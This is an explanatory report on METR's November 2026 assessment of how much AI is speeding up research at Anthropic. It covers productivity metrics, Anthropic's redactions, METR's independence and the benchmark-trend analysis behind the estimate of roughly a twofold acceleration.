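# METR's November 2026 assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

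## The question METR was asked and what was known before

On November 5, 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published an assessment of whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on internal data and interviews. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear statement and a gradable result) about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR guessed AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, though other factors probably counted for more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because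 Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies what advanced AI systems can do and what dangers they pose. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and free model use from the companies it works with, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

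The assessment addressed whether Anthropic's internal capabilities are growing faster than before and how much of any change is due to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Capabilities can start growing faster for other reasons, such as a company spending more on training or people finding a better method. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had already found an acceleration on three of four capability measures and tentatively attributed it to one such advance, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

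### How a model can help build its successor

Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the computing infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Testing an idea takes both kinds of work. Someone proposes a change to the model's design or training data, someone writes the code, and a small trial run on the company's chips shows whether the change helps. Most changes don't, and the few that keep helping in repeated trials go into the large training run that produces the next model.

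This process uses two separate compute budgets. Research compute goes to experiments that test ideas for better models, and training compute goes to training the models. A company can have plenty of one and not enough of the other.

Language models now do much of the coding, which takes up a large part of a researcher's week. So a lab that improves its model also improves one of its own research tools. This may help it build the next model sooner, and that model is a better tool still. This process is called recursive self-improvement once AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, which then do more of that work. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic used the term only for an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote that it had not reached that point.

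### Three speeds that are easy to confuse

Suppose an experiment takes a day to set up and a week to run, and AI cuts the set-up to an hour. With an eight-hour working day, the researcher is eight times as fast at that step, but the result still arrives after a little more than seven days instead of eight, about 12% sooner. The researcher can spend the spare hours setting up more experiments, but those need chips too and have to wait if the chips are busy. The researcher can still use the time to choose experiments better or catch mistakes before a run starts, which helps, but by much less than a factor of eight.

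Labour uplift is the factor by which AI help multiplies researchers' useful work. It can be defined in several ways, which Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research distinguished in April 2026 in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The first is how much faster every employee would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, to make up for losing AI. The second is how many times as many employees the company would need. The third is how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI, which tends to overstate the uplift because some of those tasks are ones nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Greenblatt prefers the first, and the labour figures below follow it unless the text says otherwise. METR (2026) ran into the same difficulty in a survey of technical workers published in May, and asked them about the value they gained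 from AI separately from the speed.

Algorithmic progress is the discovery of ways to get more capability out of the same amount of training compute. Researchers' labour is one input to it and research compute is the other. Greenblatt's rough formula multiplies the two, each raised to a power:

speed of algorithmic progress = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth factor of research compute)^0.45

If research compute stays constant, a fourfold labour uplift makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. With an exponent of 0.7 on labour, progress would be 2.6 times as fast, and with 0.3 it would be 1.5 times as fast, so the choice of exponent affects the result more than most disputes about the uplift do.

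The last speed is that of overall capability progress. A common measure is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Since the two multiply, their growth rates add, so faster algorithmic progress speeds up only its own share of the total. Greenblatt puts that share at two thirds, with growth in training compute supplying the other third. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would then make overall progress about 1.67 times as fast (2/3 × 2 + 1/3). A fourfold labour uplift, which speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.15, speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.75. Doubling the overall pace would take a labour uplift of about 5.3.

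METR's "about twice as fast" belongs at this last stage. It is a capability acceleration, meaning how many times faster a developer's models are improving now than in an earlier period. A day after the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

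### What Anthropic had published by June

Most of the public numbers before November concerned labour, and the best known came from the June essay. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase after review. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. The number of lines an engineer merged per day held steady from 2021 through 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and was eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the increase was recent, as Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, put the multiple at 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026.

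Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. A trial that METR ran with open-source developers in early 2025 gives some evidence of how much AI inflates line counts. Developers who worked both with and without AI added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use it. People also have AI write things of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public.

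The essay also reported tests of research skill, which are harder to dismiss. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, and the compute cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

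Anthropic says judgement is the weakest point of current models. To test it, the company reviewed real research sessions and found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to each moment and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. The comparison favours Claude because Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong, so the improvement between models is more useful than the comparison with humans.

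These are all inputs to research. A company could merge eight times as much code and hand whole experiments to its models while the models kept improving at the same rate as before.

### What outsiders expected

When Anthropic described Mythos Preview in April, it included a staff survey in which respondents put their productivity gain from the model at about fourfold, a figure outsiders argued over that spring. Greenblatt did not believe that labour uplift was that high. Redwood Research guessed in April that the uplift was a factor of about 1.55 across all work and 1.75 for research engineering alone, and Greenblatt suspected that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. A real fourfold uplift would have shortened Greenblatt's median forecast for AI that automates coding from four years to about 1.3.

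The writer Benjamin Todd reached nearly the same estimate that spring. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he took a labour uplift of 1.6 and concluded that AI progress as a whole was running about 1.2 times as fast as it otherwise would. He found it odd that Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's internal index of test scores. But it was a single model, and he thought a fluke or an unusually large jump in training compute was a better explanation than faster research. Anthropic wrote in April that the acceleration was well short of a sustained doubling due to AI.

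By July, at least one estimate had risen because of the code figures. Kwa calculated the speedup from an eightfold increase in code, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic model gives the square root of eight, about 2.8. Adjusting for AI being less helpful with high-stakes code lowers this to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa settled on roughly 2.5. The figure could fall to around 2 if the code is wordier, and help with work other than coding would raise it. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agreed with the method.

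Comparing these guesses with METR's later finding requires converting them into estimates of overall progress. The table shows the results, using Greenblatt's constants and assuming no change in research compute.

| Labour uplift | Where the figure comes from | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess, April 2026 | 1.27 times as fast | 1.18 times as fast |
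| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate, July 2026 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| 5.3 | Needed for a doubling | 2.5 | 2 |

Kwa thought a doubling was closer than the second row suggests, and possible within the next year or so. Kwa's analysis stopped at the algorithmic stage and compared the result directly with a doubling, which put the necessary uplift at about 3.5. By that measure, the staff's own estimate of four would already have meant a doubling, but Greenblatt and Todd both thought that estimate was too high. Greenblatt's full calculation requires an uplift of about 5.3, so even four would not be enough.

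The November finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already speeding up research much more than he had expected. The surprise puzzled Mowshowitz, because Anthropic itself had put the speedup at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier.

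Sceptics did have reason for caution, much of it from METR's own work. In its early-2025 trial, METR let experienced open-source developers use AI on some tasks and not on others. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. That result is now old, and METR had trouble updating it. METR (2026) explained in February that developers had become reluctant to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and that 30% to 50% of those it asked were holding back tasks they did not want to do unaided. The new trial was therefore missing the people and tasks that AI helps most, and probably understated the speedup. The earlier trial still showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them at all.

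In May METR applied that lesson to Anthropic's February case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion for the models of the time but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey behind the case was small and coarsely worded, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic had also overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research a great deal well before automating all of it. METR asked for better surveys and for other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

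## What METR could see and what the public cannot

Three months after that review, Anthropic gave METR much more access. The work ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and Bot Mutiny puts the team's size at the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees, which comes to about half a year of one person's time. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and how much the staff used AI.

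METR described its access as unprecedented. Mowshowitz quotes its list of what Anthropic provided, which includes metrics on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and on reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scores well. Anthropic provided the training compute for each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of the AI speedup and its forecasts for a future model. METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which the company assesses the dangers its models pose. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the assessment.

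A model that never goes on sale has no launch date, so it is hard to place on a trend line. METR could use the date such a model became available to most Anthropic employees, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). People who follow only public launches miss the period when a model is already in use inside the company, possibly to help develop its successor.

METR did not test the unreleased models itself. It neither requested nor received permission to do so, so it used Anthropic's scores. Testing one or two of the models would have shown little about the rate of improvement, which depends on a long series of models, but it would have let METR check Anthropic's scores. In a separate evaluation, recorded on its *Updates* page, METR did test one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, before its release in September.

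METR got closer access to Anthropic only near the end of the acceleration assessment, which rests on records and interviews. On October 15, with two weeks of the assessment left, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees got workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

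### Who controlled what

METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided what METR could see and how much of it METR could publish. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, although Brinsa notes that the access still exceeded METR's expectations. Before publication, Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement.

As a safeguard, METR's approach to risk assessment, published on October 14, 2026, lets it disclose whether a company has used its redaction rights and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted information. The second disclosure matters more because almost any document about a company's internal data will have something removed, and a reader who knows only that can't tell whether it was a server name or the main reason for the conclusion. If METR makes both disclosures, a company can still hide the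 evidence, but it can't make a finding look better supported in public than it is.

These terms were better than METR's previous ones. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. They had agreed to the work before the new access arrangements and expected different terms in future. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion. But a veto is a problem even if no published review is altered, because readers might never hear of a review that a company had blocked. In the November assessment, Anthropic's redaction rights covered non-public information, so it had no obvious ground for removing an opinion it disliked.

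### What Anthropic removed

The better terms came with much heavier redaction. Redactions earlier in the year had mattered little. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and found five redactions in it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. In November, the redactions covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely.

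METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items were key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. But METR wrote that either the table or a note in the text covers every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

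The gaps fall unevenly across the findings:

| Subject | What METR published | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement | The trend in Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI's share of the speedup | A guess of about 80%, along with comments and informal polls from staff | METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup |
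| Obstacles to going faster | The conclusion that METR saw none that would prevent it | The analysis of bottlenecks |
| Future models | No forecasts | Anthropic's forecasts for a future model |

The estimates of algorithmic progress are not public, which makes the result much harder to check. With them, a reader could see whether the staff's productivity leads to a plausible rate of algorithmic progress, and whether that rate fits the benchmark scores. Instead, readers have to connect the productivity to the scores using assumptions like Greenblatt's exponents. METR also published no separate figures for each stage of training, so readers can't tell whether the speedup comes mostly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning.

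Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted text, points out that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued. The interviews and staff polls still in the public text provide some evidence of how AI affects people's work, but weaker evidence of how much each cause contributed to a company-wide speedup.

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on X, in a post that Brinsa cites from an Associated Press story. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to pin down. He accepted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for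 outsiders to check, but said the missing details were sensitive business information that rivals could use to speed up their own research.

Anthropic kept to this position when a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions. In a December 4 letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused to give the committee the unredacted text. White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, conceded that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

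The argument about rivals is plausible for at least some of what is missing. If Anthropic's records showed that its experiments are mostly delayed by a shortage of chips and hardly ever by a shortage of people, a competitor that learned this would know to buy chips before hiring. A competitor could also use estimates of algorithmic progress to judge how much it could gain from better methods. Someone who worries about AI developing too fast might want such details kept private even if they don't care about Anthropic's profits. But commercial and safety motives lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a given one, or whether a vaguer version of the evidence would have been safe to publish.

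METR could have helped readers with that question, as it did in March when it reviewed the sabotage report. It examined whether Anthropic had given the right reason for each redaction, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public's interest in transparency, and whether they mattered to METR's disagreements with the company. Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found the labels appropriate, though it pointed out that one of the passages was only commercially sensitive. In November, according to Brinsa, METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

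### Money, jobs and future access

Because readers have to rely on METR, its ties to Anthropic matter more than they would if the evidence were public. Anthropic did not pay for the assessment, but it supplied free tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure model use. METR used most of them for data analysis. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction. It does not seem short of other money. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR wrote that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

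One member of the assessment team had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict review that person's work. The review is a reasonable remedy for one case, but evaluators and AI companies hire from the same small pool of people. An evaluator who may want to work at a company one day has some reason not to annoy it, even without an offer. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an appeal for donations that METR has to compete directly with the labs for staff and is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

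METR also disclosed that Anthropic had cut back the scope of the work. The original plan included a check of how the company divides its compute between improving capabilities and making models safe, but Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic therefore had no unwelcome finding to suppress, though it may have guessed what METR would find. Knowing the split would have helped in understanding the speedup as well as in judging Anthropic's priorities. If a company moves research compute from safety to capabilities, its models can improve faster without any extra help from AI.

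METR's need for access is the dependence it can do least about. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect what companies let it see in future. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this test better than most auditors, since companies normally pay their auditors. But however much it receives in donations, it can't study internal data unless companies give it access.

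Shutting METR out would hurt Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. In September the company publicly committed to stronger outside assessment, and it has also signed a White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with independent evaluators. If METR lost its access soon after criticising Anthropic, people would notice. But a company could retaliate in smaller ways, such as turning down a few more requests or taking longer to answer them, and outsiders couldn't tell this from ordinary caution.

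### Trusting a conclusion without its evidence

Some findings depend more than others on evidence the public cannot see. The published index of benchmark scores alone gives a speedup of about 1.9, and METR's overall judgement, after seeing everything, was about 2. The redacted evidence therefore changed the central estimate little, though it may have made METR more confident that the index reflects a real change. Without that evidence, a reader would still have some reason to believe in a large acceleration, but much less reason to believe that AI causes 80% of it.

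The redacted material also seems less decisive than readers might assume. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The assessment team was not unanimous about the doubling even after reading the evidence and questioning staff, so publishing everything would probably not settle the question. But it would let other people examine the evidence, and some of them might notice an interpretation METR missed.

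METR's record, including its public criticism of Anthropic in May, is a reason to take its word seriously. In its companion review in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speedup, so it is hard to argue that their expectations biased the result. Anthropic's agreement with the conclusions counts for less, because the company supplied the data and has an interest in how fast people think it is moving.

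METR's honesty and competence can't make up for evidence it never received. Anthropic chose what to hand over, and METR had limited means of finding out what was missing. A crude deception would have been hard to keep up across fifteen interviews and several kinds of records. Leaving out an analysis that supported the opposite conclusion would have been easier, and it could happen without any intent to mislead if staff passed on only the analyses they found most convincing.

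Investors rely on a financial auditor's short statement without seeing the company's ledgers, but the auditor applies accounting rules that other accountants know and could apply to the same books. No comparable rules exist for measuring how much AI speeds up research, which makes METR's position unusual. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raised a broader version of this problem in September, writing in a personal capacity about the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra argued that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" while companies do not make standardised claims about risk and there are no settled methods for testing them. Safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. The argument applies to the redacted parts of METR's assessment, since other researchers can't improve a method they can't see.

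Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter for outside evaluators as well as access, according to EconoTimes. One way to make METR's test repeatable without publishing the evidence would be to give a second team the same records and have it reach its own estimate before the teams compare notes. If the two teams agreed, readers would know that the estimate did not depend on which team read the records. They still would not know whether Anthropic had left anything out, and every additional group that holds the data is another target for thieves. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

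## The benchmark trend behind the 1.9 figure

Anthropic did allow METR to publish one substantial piece of evidence, a graph of how Anthropic's models' scores on its internal benchmark index, the AECI, have risen since March 2024. METR estimates that these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Outsiders have redrawn the graph, and their results depend on where they put the bend in the line and which models they include.

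### How the index works

The AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges nearly 40 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI built the ECI because a single benchmark can track progress for only a short time. Models do badly on a new benchmark at first, but Epoch AI finds that most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning that models score too high for the benchmark to distinguish better ones. It is also hard to compare two models tested on different benchmarks.

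The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and resembles the statistics that testing agencies use to compare people who sat different exams. Each model gets one number, its ability. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. Together they give an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As ability rises further, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%, and a higher slope makes the curve steeper. Here is an invented example with two models and two benchmarks:

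| | Easy benchmark (difficulty 0, slope 1) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 2, slope 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 1) | 73% | 12% |
| Model B (ability 2) | 88% | 50% |

Suppose a new model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 88%. For the formula to give 88%, slope × (ability − difficulty) has to be about 2. The slope is 2, so the new model's ability must be 1 above the benchmark's difficulty of 2. Its ability is therefore 3, two units above model A's. The comparison would work even if A had taken only the easy benchmark, because models like B, which took both, put the two tests on the same scale.

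Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties and slopes beforehand, so a computer searches for the values whose expected scores come closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They did not give the computer release dates or training compute, so any trend over time in the abilities has to come from the scores.

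The formula depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would not change its result, so someone has to choose a scale. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, at 0. The public index instead sets the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes. Those two models had abilities of 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one original unit equals about 24 points on the index. The best models gained 0.55 units a year in Ho and colleagues' data, or about 13 points.

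METR's result is the ratio of two slopes, so stretching or shifting the whole scale does not change it.

Giving each model only one number is a more serious simplification, because models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. A developer's score on any such index therefore depends partly on the mix of tests.

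### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic built its internal index by taking Epoch AI's code and adding its own benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documents, the internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, and few have results on both the internal and the public tests, so the two sets of tests are only weakly linked. A score of 150 on Anthropic's index therefore does not mean the same as 150 on the public one.

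Using hundreds of benchmarks should make the index less noisy, and private tests are less likely to leak into a model's training data. But outsiders don't know what the private tests contain. Anthropic presumably writes tests for the skills it most wants its models to have, and then trains the models in those skills. If so, the index measures progress in those skills, which may be faster than progress in general.

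Anthropic first published AECI scores in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card describes a new model's abilities and risks.) The scores appeared only as a plot, so a statistical consultant had to read the values off it for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, and noticed a mistake in the scale. Anthropic has released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and a better one that October. It had set the October model at 130 instead of the June one. The October model scores 134.3 on Epoch AI's public index. Anthropic corrected the mistake in its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7. The mistake does not affect any ratio of slopes, but one AECI point in the April plot is not quite the same size as one in later plots.

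### The bend in October 2025

METR's main estimate comes from a line that changes slope in October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. Anthropic's models therefore gained nearly as much in the past year as they would have in two years at the old pace.

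The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It describes how far the ratio could be off because there are few models and they scatter around the line. The scatter can be large. On the public index, Epoch AI's interval for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs from 129.9 to 138.7, almost nine points, or about seven months of progress at Anthropic's old pace. METR's interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, as is normal for a ratio, because lowering the earlier slope by a given amount raises the ratio more than raising the slope by the same amount lowers it.

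The interval assumes that the basic set-up is right, including the choice of models and the use of two straight lines. METR also tried other analyses and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Since 1.1 is well below the interval, the interval understates the real uncertainty, especially on the low side.

Describing the trend as two straight lines is an assumption. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration across the industry, it compared seven shapes. One was a single straight line, and another was a line that could bend once if the better fit justified the extra complexity. Others were smooth curves, such as a quadratic or an exponential, on which progress speeds up continuously. If progress follows a smooth curve, there was no distinct change in October 2025. The size of the speedup then depends on which months one compares, and today's pace is faster than the average since October 2025.

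### How one model produced both 1.86 and 4.3

Anthropic had used the same method in April, and the acceleration it measured depended heavily on the date chosen for the bend. Mythos Preview scored far above the earlier trend. The slope of Anthropic's line rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with one bend date, an acceleration of 1.86, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with another, an acceleration of about 4.3.

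Most of the difference comes from when the faster pace is assumed to have begun. Suppose a new model is 6 points above the old trend of 15.5 points a year. If the faster pace began five and a half months before the model appeared, those 6 points mean an extra 13 points a year, and the trend becomes about 28.5. If it began only six weeks before, the same 6 points mean an extra 52 a year, and the trend becomes 67.5, even though the model is no better. Outside analysts did not agree on the size of the jump either. Todd had described it as about six months of progress in two, while *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated more than eight.

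METR's estimate is much less sensitive to the date of the bend because it includes a full year of models after it. Going from 15 to 29 points a year puts the newest model 14 points above the old trend after twelve months. If the bend came a month later, the same gap would have built up in eleven months, which would raise the ratio only from 1.9 to 2.0.

Anthropic's next system card made the spring jump look like an exception. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the eight models that had set new records up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a trend of 13.6 points a year on the corrected scale. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it, within the normal error. Because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, it set no record, and Anthropic left it out of its calculation of the acceleration. Anyone who set Mythos Preview aside in April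 could reasonably conclude that the trend had not changed.

Later system cards made that harder to maintain. Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Mowshowitz reports an estimate of about 1.7 from the system card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's small models. METR got 1.9 by adding more of the recent unreleased models.

### A single jump or a lasting change

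The unreleased models matter because the public ones fit two very different explanations. Mythos Preview belongs to a new model family above Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest. Anthropic may have made one big leap with it and then continued at the old pace, or the pace itself may have changed and Mythos Preview was the first model to make this obvious.

The two explanations implied nearly the same score in April 2026. If the old pace was 15 points a year, a single leap of 6 points would put Anthropic's best model 6 points above the old trend in both April and October. A change to 29 points a year from October 2025 would put it 7 points above the old trend in April and 14 points above it in October. The one-point difference in April is much smaller than the error in a model's score, but the difference grows to eight points by October.

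The evidence on whether Mythos Preview was a one-off comes from Anthropic's best models of the summer and autumn, some of which are not public. METR included these models, dating each by when it became available inside the company, and they continue to move further from the old trend. Mowshowitz had always doubted that Mythos Preview was a one-off, but he considered that a valid reading of the public data. He argues that the internal models rule it out.

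The dating method has to be consistent, though. If a company's staff usually get a model two months before the public does, and an analyst dates old models by their public launch and new ones by when staff got them, fourteen months of progress will seem to have taken twelve, making the recent pace look 17% faster than it was.

The trend could also have jumped and become steeper at the same time. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with both changes at Mythos Preview. This fits quite well, and the new slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. But a better model can't speed up research on the day it arrives, because researchers have to learn to use it and the next model takes time to train. With a ten-week delay after staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, the ratio is 1.69. Both figures are lower than METR's but still indicate a lasting acceleration.

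METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This counts against the obvious explanation for a one-time leap, a much bigger training run. dprkay thinks METR's statement may apply only to the change of slope, and is still inclined to assume a jump because Mythos Preview is so much better than Opus 4.7, a later model. Anthropic may have used the usual amount of compute on Mythos Preview and unusually little on Opus 4.7, which could explain the gap.

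Fitted separately, the models outside the Mythos family have a recent trend of 34.8 points a year, steeper than the 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. This can't last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that the smaller models are catching up partly by training on the Mythos models' output, a technique called distillation. A trend based only on the models that most customers use could therefore exaggerate how fast Anthropic's best models are improving.

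dprkay's own conclusion is that METR is right about the current pace of roughly two, but that the pace for much of 2026 was nearer 1.5. The public graph has too few models to confirm this. dprkay also considers it possible that the bend is just noise that happens to match what people expected to see.

### Why other developers' models lower the estimate

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. If the recent trend is still about 29 points a year, the earlier trend was about 21 points a year instead of 15. The industry as a whole was improving faster than Anthropic before October 2025, so the past year's acceleration is smaller when measured against the industry's record.

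Anthropic's models improved more slowly than OpenAI's on Ho and colleagues' ability scores. Anthropic's scores rose from 1.67 with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to 2.26 with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, or about 0.49 units a year. OpenAI's rose from 1.77 with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 2.65 with GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 0.71 units a year, which is almost one and a half times as fast. The comparison is rough because scores depend on how long each model is allowed to think before it answers.

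In a note added to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the public ECI shows two bends. OpenAI's trend became about twice as steep in mid-to-late 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's trend had been slightly steeper than OpenAI's until then, but it did not change until late 2025, when it also became about twice as steep. Each company therefore doubled its pace once, about a year apart, and the industry's best models did not start improving four times as fast. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was late to the same advance, which would mean AI contributed less to Anthropic's speedup.

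METR gives two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would inflate the 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In that case, other companies' high scores in 2024 and 2025 would overstate how good their models were, and Anthropic's own record would be the better guide to how fast capabilities were growing.

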